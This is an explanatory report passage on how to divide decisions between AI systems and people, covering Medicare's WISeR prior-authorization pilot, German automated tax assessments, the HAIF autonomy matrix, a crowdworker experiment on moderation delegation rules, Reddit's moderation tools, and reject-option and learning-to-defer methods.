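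The federal government uses a similar rule in WISeR, a trial in traditional Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for older Americans. The trial began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run through 2031. Private companies use AI to review requests for services such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives the aim as automatic approval "wherever possible" and requires a human clinician to review every refusal. The trial excludes emergency care and services where delay would pose a substantial risk.

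Early figures suggest that clinicians still review many requests. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, a critical account, reports that officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try. The vendor there, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals. If so, clinicians had to handle at least the other 38%.

Critics cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* raise the main objection to the rule, that busy clinicians reviewing cases will tend to defer to the AI. Vendors also have a financial reason to refuse requests, because they receive a share of the savings. CMS tries to offset this incentive with audits and penalties for inaccurate decisions. Vendors must also process unlimited resubmissions at their own expense, and they lose their payment for a refusal if an appeal succeeds.

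It isn't clear yet whether these safeguards work. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country over the program's first six months. Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to baseline and the other covered services by 19.5%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the program introduced the approval requirement and the AI at the same time.

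Delay has been a problem as well. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, write that government records show delays, denials and reports of patient harm. Their organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to get the records. Requiring people to review refusals does not help a patient whose request is stuck in a faulty portal. CMS sets a 72-hour target for most decisions, but TechTarget reports that within three months it had asked at least four of the six vendors to explain, or submit plans to fix, problems that included slow responses.

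WISeR was still operating in autumn 2026 despite attempts to stop it. In May, the Government Accountability Office found that the program counts as a federal rule, which means Congress can overturn it. That finding led Democrats to introduce resolutions to do so, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot*. In June, a House committee voted to block the program's funding, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026).

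CMS has also added a condition based on the provider's record. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) describes a "gold card", planned to start in Washington state in July, that exempts providers from review if they have made at least ten requests and at least 90% were approved. This could save work for both sides, but it relies on providers behaving the same way once nobody is checking each request.

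Europe's General Data Protection Regulation has a broader limit. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Unlike SB 1120, the article doesn't distinguish between approval and refusal. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it.

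### German tax returns

A law can authorize fully automated decisions. Germany's tax code, for example, allows software to issue an income tax assessment if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. A risk filter looks for such reasons and sends the returns it selects to officials.

Although the law allows automation unless there is a reason against it, officials still handle most tax returns. The fully automated share was 12.9% in 2022, 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024, according to federal government figures in the Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). In the state of Baden-Württemberg, it reached 18% in 2025.

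The 18% figure confused some opposition legislators, who understood the state's finance minister to have said that AI was processing these returns. They asked for the legal basis. The ministry replied, in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026), that the risk filter doesn't use AI. The ministry cites Article 22 and the tax code among its legal bases and doesn't ask taxpayers for consent.

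IWW's *Nordrhein-Westfalen weitet Pilotprojekt aus* reports that four tax offices in North Rhine-Westphalia began testing an AI addition to the filter in May 2025, and four more joined in October. The AI looks for returns that need no checking, starting with those of ordinary employees. It helps decide which returns are delegated, while conventional software can still calculate the tax.

The law also requires officials to check some returns chosen at random, whatever the filter finds. They must examine these returns in full, not just the points the filter flags. Rhineland-Palatinate cut its random share from 3% to 2% from tax year 2018, in line with other states, according to the state audit office's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020). Without such a sample, the tax office would learn little about errors in the returns the filter lets through.

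A filter can also fail to cover some of the cases it should assess. In Baden-Württemberg, the risk check could handle at most seven rental properties per return, so officials had to process returns with eight or more without it. The state's auditors, the Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020), found clearly more errors in those returns and took this as evidence that the filter works. They may be right, but owners of that many properties probably also have more complicated taxes. In Bavaria, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) records defects in the state's filter more than ten years after its introduction, including serious flaws in how it assigned returns to risk classes.

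A newer pilot selects cases using simple facts about the taxpayer. Steuertipps' *Steuerbescheid als Vorschlag* explains that tax offices in five states now send some people a proposed tax assessment. To qualify, people must have only wage or pension income, use no tax adviser and not have filed a return for that year. They can accept the proposal or file a return as usual, so they have to check it themselves and notice any deductions that the tax office doesn't know about.

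### A matrix for setting the AI's autonomy

The rules so far mostly assign individual cases. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a way for teams to decide how much autonomy an AI should have on each task. The team rates how well defined the task is, how easily people can verify the output, how costly an error would be, and how well the AI has performed on that type of task before. A matrix then gives one of four tiers:

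- **Tier 1:** a person does the work with help from the AI.
- **Tier 2:** the AI produces the output, and a person reviews all of it before delivery.
- **Tier 3:** the AI's output goes out, and people check a sample afterward, starting at 20%.
- **Tier 4:** the AI works independently within set limits, with exceptions going to people and periodic audits.

| Structure / verifiability / demonstrated capability | Low cost of error | Medium | High |
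|---|---|---|---|
| High / high / mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High / high / established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High / medium / established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium / medium / established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium / medium / emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Low structure or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Unproven capability | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

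Only Tiers 3 and 4 let output through without a person approving it first, and they take up four of the 21 cells. Bara recommends at least three work cycles with few errors and no critical ones before a task moves from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more such cycles before Tier 3 and another eight before Tier 4. With two-week cycles, reaching Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks, so a team that switches models twice a year might never get there if it treats each new model as unproven. Any team member can move a task down immediately after a critical error.

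Nobody has tested HAIF in the field. Bara describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates and illustrates the framework with an invented software team. Seven of the 36 possible combinations of structure, verifiability and capability match no row in the matrix, and Bara gives no default for them. One of the seven is a well-defined, easily verified task on which the AI's capability is "emerging".

The invented team doesn't always follow the matrix either. It rates an update to user documentation as medium verifiability, medium cost of error and emerging capability, and puts it in Tier 2. For those ratings, the matrix gives Tier 1 if the task's structure is low or medium, and has no row for high structure. In the story, the documentation needs significant revision, and the team moves it to Tier 1 for the next cycle.

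## An experiment in content moderation: people write the rules

The 240 crowdworkers in the experiment by Lai and colleagues wrote much simpler delegation rules than HAIF's. The researchers compared the results with two alternatives: reporting every comment that contains a chosen word, as Reddit's AutoModerator does, and reporting every comment that a model predicts to be toxic (roughly, abusive or hateful).

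### Moderating by keyword

Chad Birch, a Reddit user, wrote AutoModerator to help him run a video game community. Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019). Moderators, who are mostly volunteers, give it a word or pattern and an action, such as deleting a comment or reporting it for a person to review. They need help with the volume of removals, which came to about 17.4 million posts between March and October 2018, or 22% of everything people submitted.

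In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) drew on more than a year of moderating on Reddit and on interviews with 16 other moderators. They found that AutoModerator made moderation more efficient. It catches a listed swear word every time, so moderators have less abuse to read, and it can show people why their post broke a rule. It also helps in picture communities, even though it can't analyze images. Robert Peck, who moderates two of them, told MIT Technology Review that he has it check titles and look for patterns typical of spam accounts.

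Keyword rules make mistakes because they ignore context. In 2016, people who wanted to discuss Donald Trump's remark about grabbing women had to quote or describe it, and keyword rules flagged their posts for the language. The posters then asked moderators to restore the posts, which offset some of the work the rules had saved. Jhaver and colleagues also found that moderators needed tools for auditing their keyword rules. *ModSandbox* (2023), based on surveys and interviews with moderators who use AutoModerator, reports that they can't estimate what a rule will do before they switch it on. It proposes software that predicts a rule's likely errors.

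A wrong report does less harm than a wrong deletion, but it still takes up a volunteer's time. Reports go into a queue. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) asked 110 moderators about this queue. Some work through it as a daily checklist, and others use it to spot patterns across their community. Many said the queue doesn't give them enough information to decide a case, so they presumably have to open the discussion and read the comment in context.

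A trained model can take some context into account. *Crossmod* (2019), a system based on interviews with 11 moderators from 10 communities, combines several classifiers trained on many past moderator decisions. Its developers tested it on simulated live conversations from two very large communities. Crossmod uses the classifiers' output to decide which cases to delegate, and its developers wanted moderators to configure it as part of their own workflow. Lai and colleagues instead based delegation on keywords, which moderators already knew how to use.

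### What a word adds to a model

A delegation rule in the experiment requires both the chosen word and a toxic prediction, so it can never produce more reports than an AutoModerator rule for the same word.

Adding a word could make the model's reports more precise in two ways. The simpler is that the word picks out comments that are more often toxic to begin with. Suppose a model catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of comments are toxic, 1,000 comments yield 80 correct flags and 18 wrong ones, a precision of 82%. If half of the comments containing some insult are toxic, 1,000 of those yield 400 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, a precision of 98%. The model is no better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, but it has fewer harmless comments to flag by mistake.

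Now suppose that 90% of 1,000 comments with the insult are toxic. The model would flag 720 of the 900 toxic comments and 2 of the 100 harmless ones. Reporting all 1,000 would catch another 180 toxic comments but add 98 wrong reports, so a moderator might reasonably report them all without using the model.

The model may also be unusually good at judging comments that contain the word, as it was with "you" on Wikipedia.

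### The model and its two sets of comments

Lai and colleagues trained their model on 70,000 comments from the Wikipedia collection that underlies Perspective, a widely used service for detecting toxic comments. Participants in the Wikipedia half of the experiment wrote rules for another 23,000 comments from that collection. The rest wrote rules for 22,000 Reddit comments from a hate speech dataset not used in training, which was meant to create a distribution shift.

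The model has two stages, each built on the language model BERT. The first selects the words that seem relevant, and the second uses only those words to predict whether the comment is toxic. Anyone can therefore see which words a prediction is based on, although the selection may not match a person's reasons. On average, the model kept 15% of the text in comments it classified as toxic and 2% of the text in other comments.

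The model did worse on Reddit, where its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of toxic comments caught, fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. Making the model more cautious didn't help much. Even when it reported only comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, its precision on Reddit was 0.58, meaning about 42% of its reports were wrong.

Before recruiting anyone, Lai and colleagues used the correct labels to check whether good rules existed. They took every word that appeared in at least 100 comments and calculated the model's precision on the comments containing it. On each dataset, precision for each of the ten best words was higher than the model's overall precision, so good rules did exist. But on Reddit, two insults were such strong signs of toxicity that reporting every comment containing them worked better than using the model. Participants didn't have the labels,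 so they had to find useful words by reading comments.

### What the participants did

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Half worked on Wikipedia comments and half on Reddit comments, and within each half Lai and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people to each of four versions of the task:

- **Keywords only:** participants searched for a word and read the comments that contained it. Each word they chose became an AutoModerator-style rule.
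- **Predictions:** the search results also showed whether the model considered each comment toxic. Each chosen word became a delegation rule.
- **Predictions and highlights:** the interface also highlighted the words behind each toxic prediction.
- **Predictions, highlights and word list:** participants also saw the 15 words that the model relied on most often.

In the three versions with a model, participants could filter search results by the model's prediction and see how many matching comments it had flagged. Someone considering the word "you" for a rule could search for it, read the flagged comments and judge how many should have been flagged. Nobody saw correct labels or any figures on the model's accuracy. This is realistic because a moderation team that adopts an existing model often has no labeled comments of its own to test it on.

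Everyone had to submit at least ten rules and could then stop whenever they were satisfied. Six people failed a simple check on recognizing toxic comments, which left 234 in the analysis.

### How the rules were scored

The experiment has three main measures, and they can rank the same rules differently. For one delegation rule, the precision is:

precision of a rule = toxic comments that contain the word and that the model flags ÷ all comments that contain the word and that the model flags

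Average precision is the mean over a participant's n rules:

average precision = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

Union precision treats the rules as one set and counts each reported comment once, however many of the words it contains:

union precision = toxic comments reported under any rule ÷ all comments reported under any rule

The third measure, which Lai and colleagues call the reward, is a difference instead of a ratio:

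reward = toxic comments reported − harmless comments reported

For participants in the keywords-only version, the formulas are the same without the model's flag.

Suppose someone chooses "you" and "stupid" as rules for 1,000 comments. Of the 400 comments with "you", 80 are toxic. The model flags 75 of the 400, and 60 of those flags are correct. The table gives made-up figures for both words, with the number of toxic comments in parentheses.

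| | Word and model | Word alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reports for "you" | 75 (60) | 400 (80) |
| Reports for "stupid" | 20 (19) | 30 (21) |
| Comments counted under both words | 15 (15) | 20 (16) |
| All reports, counted once | 80 (64) | 410 (85) |
| Average precision | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| Union precision | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Reward | 48 | −240 |

Average precision weights rare and common words equally, so "stupid" raises it to 0.875. Union precision is lower because most of the reports come from "you". The word-alone rules find 21 more toxic comments but produce 309 more wrong reports.

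Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones. The bonus couldn't go below zero or above $2. A new rule raised the bonus whenever more than half of the reports it added were correct. People trying to maximize their bonus should therefore have accepted many rules that would lower their precision, so precision is a slightly odd measure of their performance. Lai and colleagues preferred it to the reward because the reward was volatile. On Reddit especially, the reward depended heavily on whether a participant happened to think of one or two very productive words.

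### People found better regions on both datasets

The participants' delegation rules were more precise than the model alone on both Wikipedia and Reddit, by both average and union precision (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The participants spent only about ten minutes writing rules, and 149 of the 234 said they knew little or nothing about content moderation.

The comparison with keyword rules came out differently on the two datasets:

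| Delegation rules compared with keyword rules | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | Higher | No clear difference |
| Union precision | Higher | No clear difference, but lower for the word-list group |
| Reward | Higher | No clear difference, but lower for the word-list group |

On Wikipedia, the model alone beat the keyword rules, and delegation did better still. Lai and colleagues rightly count this as complementary performance, but "people alone" here means people writing AutoModerator-style rules, and nobody judged the individual comments. Careful readers might well have been more precise than any of the rules.

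On Reddit, average precision was about the same in all four groups (p = 0.864). Delegation improved a poor model, but only to roughly the level people reached without one. The insults that work well by themselves probably explain much of this, since a model adds little when one word nearly decides the case. Word lists also did well in *Decoding the Rule Book*, where Kim, Beniwal and colleagues found that tables of scored expressions, extracted from Reddit communities' past removals, performed about as well as neural moderation models.

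The delegation rules with the highest reward weren't all swear words. Besides "you" on Wikipedia, they included "her" on Reddit.

The participants' confidence is more worrying. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust in the model at 3.63 on average and their confidence that their rules improved it at 3.73. Neither rating differed significantly between Wikipedia and Reddit, although the model was much worse on Reddit. People who had just spent ten minutes looking at its predictions seem not to have noticed or minded, so their confidence would be a poor guide to whether their rules were ready to use.

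### Faster rules from a misleading list

Neither the highlights nor the word list, both meant to help people understand the model, led to clearly better rules on either dataset. But participants who had the word list wrote more rules per minute than those who saw only predictions (p = 0.031), and about as many as the keywords-only group. They also submitted slightly more rules than the keywords-only group, 12.3 on average compared with 10.6.

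Much of the speed came from copying words from the list. Participants who had the list wrote rules that overlapped far more with the model's frequent words than other participants' rules did. Copying did little harm on Wikipedia, where most of the 15 listed words were more precise than the model overall. On Reddit, only six of the 15 words were more precise than the model.

One common swear word shows how this can go wrong. It was a good rule on Wikipedia, where people seldom swear casually. There, 61% to 70% of participants in the groups with a model chose it, compared with 37% of the keywords-only group. On Reddit, where people use the word in many kinds of harmless comments, it wasn't among the keywords-only group's ten most popular choices, but 55% to 59% of participants in each group with a model still chose it.

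The word-list group had lower union precision on Reddit than the keywords-only group (p = 0.004) and the predictions group (p = 0.028). Lai and colleagues attribute this to priming: people adopted words because they had seen them, without checking how the model did on them. That seems likely, but the swear word was almost as popular among participants who never saw the list. The word-list group also had highlights, which the predictions group didn't, and it did not differ significantly from the group with highlights alone. So the p-values are weaker evidence against the list itself than they appear.

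The list's basic flaw is that it ranks words by how often the model relies on them rather than by how often the model is right when it does. Lai and colleagues suggest ranking words by something closer to precision, such as the model's confidence, or reminding people to look for wrong predictions before they add a rule.

### What higher precision doesn't settle

Lai and colleagues defend taking no action on comments outside the rules by pointing out that AutoModerator already works this way. Volunteers can't read everything, so they care less about finding every toxic comment than about not wasting their time. This is reasonable for a small community, but it means the experiment doesn't measure h₂, people's accuracy on the cases a rule leaves to them.

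Precision doesn't give a₁, the AI's accuracy inside the region, either. In the made-up example, the model's flags on comments with "you" are 80% precise, but its accuracy on all 400 is 91% because it also correctly leaves 305 harmless comments alone. A model that never flagged anything would still be 80% accurate on the same comments, because 320 of them are harmless. Comparing delegation with human review therefore requires counting the harmful comments the model misses as well as the harmless ones it flags. Lai and colleagues also use "coverage" to mean the number of comments the rules take in, rather than a share of all cases.

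A narrower region can also raise precision while lowering the reward. Suppose a model alone makes 2,000 reports, of which 1,600 are correct, and a set of delegation rules keeps 1,000 of them, of which 900 are correct. Precision rises from 80% to 90%, but the reward falls from 1,200 to 800, because the rules discard 700 correct reports to avoid 300 wrong ones. The rules are worthwhile only if a wrong report does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The experiment's results compare the reward, which determined people's bonuses, between the groups but not with the model alone, so on Wikipedia the model alone might have earned a higher reward.

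Wrong reports evidently did matter that much to the moderators who had asked Lai and colleagues to switch off an earlier version of the model. But raising the model's threshold might also have reduced wrong reports. Lai and colleagues show that this works badly on Reddit. A fair test on Wikipedia would set the threshold so that the model made as many reports as it did under the participants' rules, then compare the results. Without that test, it's hard to say how much of the gain on Wikipedia came from people's judgment about words and how much from reporting less.

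The scores also come from the same collections of comments that participants searched while writing their rules. Participants saw no correct labels and each rule was only a word, so they had little opportunity to tailor the rules to quirks of the data. But the experiment can't show how well the rules would work on new comments after commenters have learned which words to avoid. Lai and colleagues leave the question of how to update rules after deployment to later work.

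The researchers expect real moderators to do better than crowdworkers, because moderators know their communities and have records of past decisions. They may be right, but experienced moderators might also gain less from a model, since they would presumably write better keyword rules too. The experiment offers no evidence either way. It also provides little evidence about large sets of rules, because most people stopped soon after writing the required ten.

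Distribution shift is also not the only possible explanation for the difference between the Wikipedia and Reddit results. The model was worse on Reddit, but the comments were also of a different kind, and American crowdworkers may know more about how people insult each other there. Lai and colleagues acknowledge all this. A cleaner design would have used the Reddit comments to compare a model trained on Reddit with one trained on Wikipedia. If delegation beat keywords with the first model but not the second, the shift would be the likely reason.

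### From keywords to rules in plain language

Nobody appears to have published a replication, with moderators or anyone else. Some later research no longer relies on people to find the boundary. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), for example, uses an algorithm to learn the delegation rules. In other work, people still write the rules but can use more than single words.

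The closest later study of how people build moderation filters is *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), in which 37 non-programmers made them for their own use. They tried labeling examples, writing rules and writing instructions for a large language model. The instructions produced the best filters, although participants preferred different starting methods in different situations. With all three methods, they struggled to improve a filter after the first version. Some mixed the methods by pasting examples into their instructions or wording the instructions like rules. *Promptimizer* (2025) addresses the difficulty of improving filters by letting users lead the optimization of their own prompts.

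These filters are conditional delegation in a slightly different sense. Lai and colleagues' participants decided where to trust a finished model, while these participants told a system what to catch. In practice, the two are hard to separate once a language model applies the rules. If the model keeps flagging friendly sarcasm as abuse, a user can rewrite the definition of abuse or tell the model to leave sarcastic comments alone. The second option limits which comments are delegated to the model.

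In August 2026 Reddit announced wider access to Rules Hub, in which moderators write a rule in ordinary prose and a language model judges whether a post or comment violates the rule's intent. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, complained that AutoModerator depends on "brittle keyword matching" that few people on a moderation team understand, according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules*. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules Hub and two other tools will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, but that AutoModerator will keep its other functions.

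Moderators choose which rules the software enforces and how it handles violations. It can send a post to the review queue, filter it or remove it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*). A community could therefore delegate rule by rule. Suppose its moderators test two rules on old posts. The model flags 40 posts as personal attacks, and the moderators agree with 38 of the flags. It flags another 40 as off topic, and they agree with only 24. They could let the software remove personal attacks by itself and send suspected off-topic posts to the queue.

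Moderators can run this kind of trial in Rules Hub, which lets them test a rule on older posts before switching it on and then inspect logs of why the system acted, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). The crowdworkers could similarly see the model's predictions on existing comments, but moderators also know what they did with the older posts at the time. They still need to read some posts that the model didn't flag, because otherwise they will only learn which posts it flags wrongly, not which violations it misses.

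Replacing keywords with rules that a language model interprets removes a safeguard. A moderator can check whether a comment contains "you" without consulting the model. In the experiment, the keywords therefore limited the damage a bad model could do, because it could act only on comments that contained one of them. When a language model interprets "no personal attacks", the same judgment determines whether the rule applies and whether the comment breaks it. A community could add an independent limit, for example by allowing automatic removal only of comments that users have also reported.

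Reddit tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities before opening it to all new ones, and it plans a broader release later in 2026. None of the August news reports gives an error rate. ZURB, a secondhand source, reports that moderators have complained that the tool can enforce only two of eight rules. Reddit says Rules Hub isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities, which have the most comments to moderate.

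## Finding the boundary from data: thresholds, learned routing and discovered rules

Lai and colleagues' crowdworkers looked for the boundary by reading comments and picking words. An organization that has kept past cases and their correct answers can use software to look for it instead. The easiest starting point is a threshold on the confidence score that most models produce with each prediction.

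### Chow's rule

The theory of such thresholds dates from early work on pattern recognition, in which a machine could reject an input instead of classifying it. C. K. Chow first studied the problem in 1957, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), and described the best possible rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In Chow's model, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarizes it, errors have one cost and rejections another. The machine should abstain when the expected cost of predicting is higher than the cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and p is the probability that the machine's best guess is right, then:

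reject if 1 − p > c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes/no question with c = 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both produce a yes, so an inaccurate score does harm only when it puts a case on the wrong side of a threshold.

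Chow's c combines everything that happens after a rejection into one number. To set a threshold for delegation, it helps to split that number up, because the person who takes over costs money and also makes mistakes. With L and r again standing for the costs of a mistake and a human decision, and e for the person's error rate:

expected cost if the AI decides = (1 − p)·L

expected cost if a person decides = r + e·L

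hand over if p < 1 − e − r/L

Suppose a mistake costs $20, a review costs $1 and people get 5% of cases wrong. The threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 1/20, so the AI keeps cases on which it is more than 90% confident. At exactly 90%, either choice costs $2 on average. If people never made mistakes, the threshold would be 95%. With the 5% error rate, raising the cost of a mistake to $200 moves the threshold only to 94.5%. No mistake cost can push it past 95%, because handing over a case doesn't help if the person is just as likely to get it wrong.

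The 5% has to be people's error rate on the cases near the threshold. That rate may be higher than their average, as it was in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. If people get 12% of these cases wrong, the threshold falls to 83%.

### When the scores are wrong

The calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that the AI is right on 90% of the cases it scores at 90%, 80% of those it scores at 80%, and so on. Many models' scores aren't. The table shows how the 90% threshold affects 1,000 cases if the scores are too high or too low.

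| Confidence score | Share the AI gets right | Who decides | Cost | Cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | AI | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| 85% | 97% | Person | $2,000 | $600 |

If the scores are wrong in a consistent way, recalibrating them is simple. Someone checks a sample of past cases, works out how often the AI was right at each score, and replaces the scores with those figures. Recalibration can't help when the AI is about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, as GPT-5-mini was in Xu and colleagues' study.

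Scores can also be right on average and wrong for a recognizable group. Suppose the insurer's AI gives 1,000 claims a score of 92% and gets 920 of them right, so the scores look perfectly calibrated. But it gets 97% of the 800 claims with printed receipts right, and only 72% of the 200 with handwritten ones. The threshold leaves all 1,000 with the AI. Each handwritten claim then costs an average of $5.60, compared with $2 if a person handled it, for a total loss of $720. Adding a written rule, "if the receipt is handwritten, a person decides", would prevent that loss.

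*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The insurer might require a score of 88% before the AI approves a claim and 97% before it refuses one. Separate thresholds would also make sense if wrongful refusals cost more than wrongful payments.

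Unfamiliar cases are harder to catch than ambiguous ones. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between rejecting a case because it is ambiguous and because it is novel. A claim with contradictory documents will often get a low score. A claim from a country that was missing from the training data may get 99%, because the score only compares the possible answers with each other. Catching such a claim requires a separate check of how closely it resembles the training data.

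### When reviewers have limited time

The cost-based threshold may select more cases than people have time to review. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, start from the amount of time available. Moderators can review a share α of all comments, so the model sorts comments by a review score and sends the top α to them. Its own predictions stand for the rest. With moderators who never make mistakes:

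combined accuracy = model's accuracy + α × review efficiency

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have gotten wrong. If a model is 92% accurate on 10,000 comments and moderators can read 1,000, a random selection would include about 80 of its mistakes and raise accuracy to 92.8%. A selection with a review efficiency of 40% would include 400 mistakes and raise accuracy to 96%.

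When moderators can review only a fixed number of comments, only the order of the model's confidence scores affects which comments they get. If every score were ten points too high, they would still get the comments the model was least confident about. Consistent with this, Kivlichan and colleagues found that a standard measure of calibration was a poor guide to how well a model would work with moderators.

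The researchers compared two ways of choosing which comments moderators review. The common practice is to send them the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The alternative is to send those with scores closest to 50%, where the model is least certain, so a comment that scores 99% would be among the last sent. The researchers trained models on Wikipedia comments, using five methods of estimating uncertainty, and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. They varied review capacity from 0.1% to 20% of comments.

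Sorting by uncertainty worked better. It raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, and on Wikipedia it improved the combined system more than any change of model did. The final result improved by a modest 0.01 or so on AUROC, the probability that the system ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. At high review capacities, sorting by toxicity caught more of the model's mistakes, because the model wrongly flagged comments more often than it missed toxic ones. Sorting by toxicity may also be the only practical choice for a platform that removes nothing without a moderator's approval. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that such platforms try a mixture of the two.

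On the news comments, the basic model's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.78, and its uncertainty became a somewhat worse guide to its mistakes. A training method meant to help with rare classes improved predictions but made uncertainty a worse guide. A more accurate model therefore doesn't guarantee a better choice of cases to hand over.

The moderators in all of this were simulated and always right. For real ones, the formula needs their error rate on the comments they review:

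combined accuracy = model's accuracy + α × (review efficiency − e)

If moderators get 10% of the reviewed comments wrong, the selection with 40% efficiency still raises accuracy from 92% to 95%. The random selection now lowers it to 91.8%, because moderators introduce more mistakes than they correct.

### Learning which cases people get right

A threshold uses a single error rate for people, but people are better at some cases than others. Learning to defer replaces that rate with a prediction for each case. The router, or rejector, learns from the past mistakes of both the model and the people which of them is likely to do better. If h is the person's chance of being right on this case and a is the AI's, the rule is:

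hand over if h − a > r/L

If a review costs $1 and a mistake costs $20, sending a case to a person is worthwhile only when the person's chance of being right is more than five percentage points higher than the AI's. The table compares this rule with the 90% threshold on three hypothetical claims.

| Claim | AI's chance of being right | Person's chance | Threshold sends it to | Router sends it to |
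|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost luggage, printed receipt | 97% | 94% | AI | AI |
| Faded receipt in a foreign language | 80% | 72% | Person | AI |
| Windshield, with a photo that staff know how to read | 92% | 99% | AI | Person |

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer with the example of a model that detects melanoma. The model may be inaccurate on non-pigmented tumors and pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues prove that Chow-style rejection is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input. They also consider fairness. If a judge is biased against some group, a less biased model should defer to the judge less often on that group's cases.

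Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best rule for when all errors are equally bad and review is free. The rule hands a case to a person when their chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the model's most likely answer. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so they also show how to learn the rule from data.

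Their method adds one more output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier. On each training case, the loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) falls as the model puts more weight on the correct answer. If the person got that case right, it also falls as the model puts more weight on "defer". Suppose that for some type of claim, "pay" is correct 70% of the time and "refuse" 30%, and that staff are right 80% of the time. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the weights on "pay", "refuse" and "defer" settle at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, each divided by their sum of 1.8, which gives 39%, 17% and 44%. "Defer" is the largest, so the claim goes to staff. Staff can beat 70% only because they have information that the model lacks, perhaps from talking to the customer.

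Mozannar and Sontag show that training the model alone, estimating people's accuracy separately and comparing the two can fail when the model is too simple to handle every case. If staff are excellent with printed receipts, training should concentrate on handwritten ones, even if the model becomes worse at printed ones. A model trained alone is fitted to both kinds and may do badly on both. One drawback of training the model and the estimate of people's accuracy together is that the specialized model may be a poor substitute for staff when they are unavailable.

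Later research has mostly extended the mathematics, including to routing among several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that many of the earlier loss functions lack a useful guarantee, even with a single expert. Minimizing them may miss a perfect division of cases that the models could have learned. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proposes new losses for several experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts whose availability changes.

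*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* identifies a limit that better training can't remove. The router has to accurately identify the cases where the person is better, which is difficult if that depends on information the router can't observe. Suppose a model is right on 85% of a certain type of scan. A doctor is right on 98% when she knows the patient and 60% when she doesn't, and each happens half the time. Her average is 79%, so a router that can't tell which patients she knows gives every scan to the model and gets 85%. If she could claim the scans of patients she knows and leave the rest to the model, accuracy would be 91.5%. There is also a limit in the other direction, because a router that could predict the person's decisions in full detail might make the person unnecessary.

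### The data that routers need

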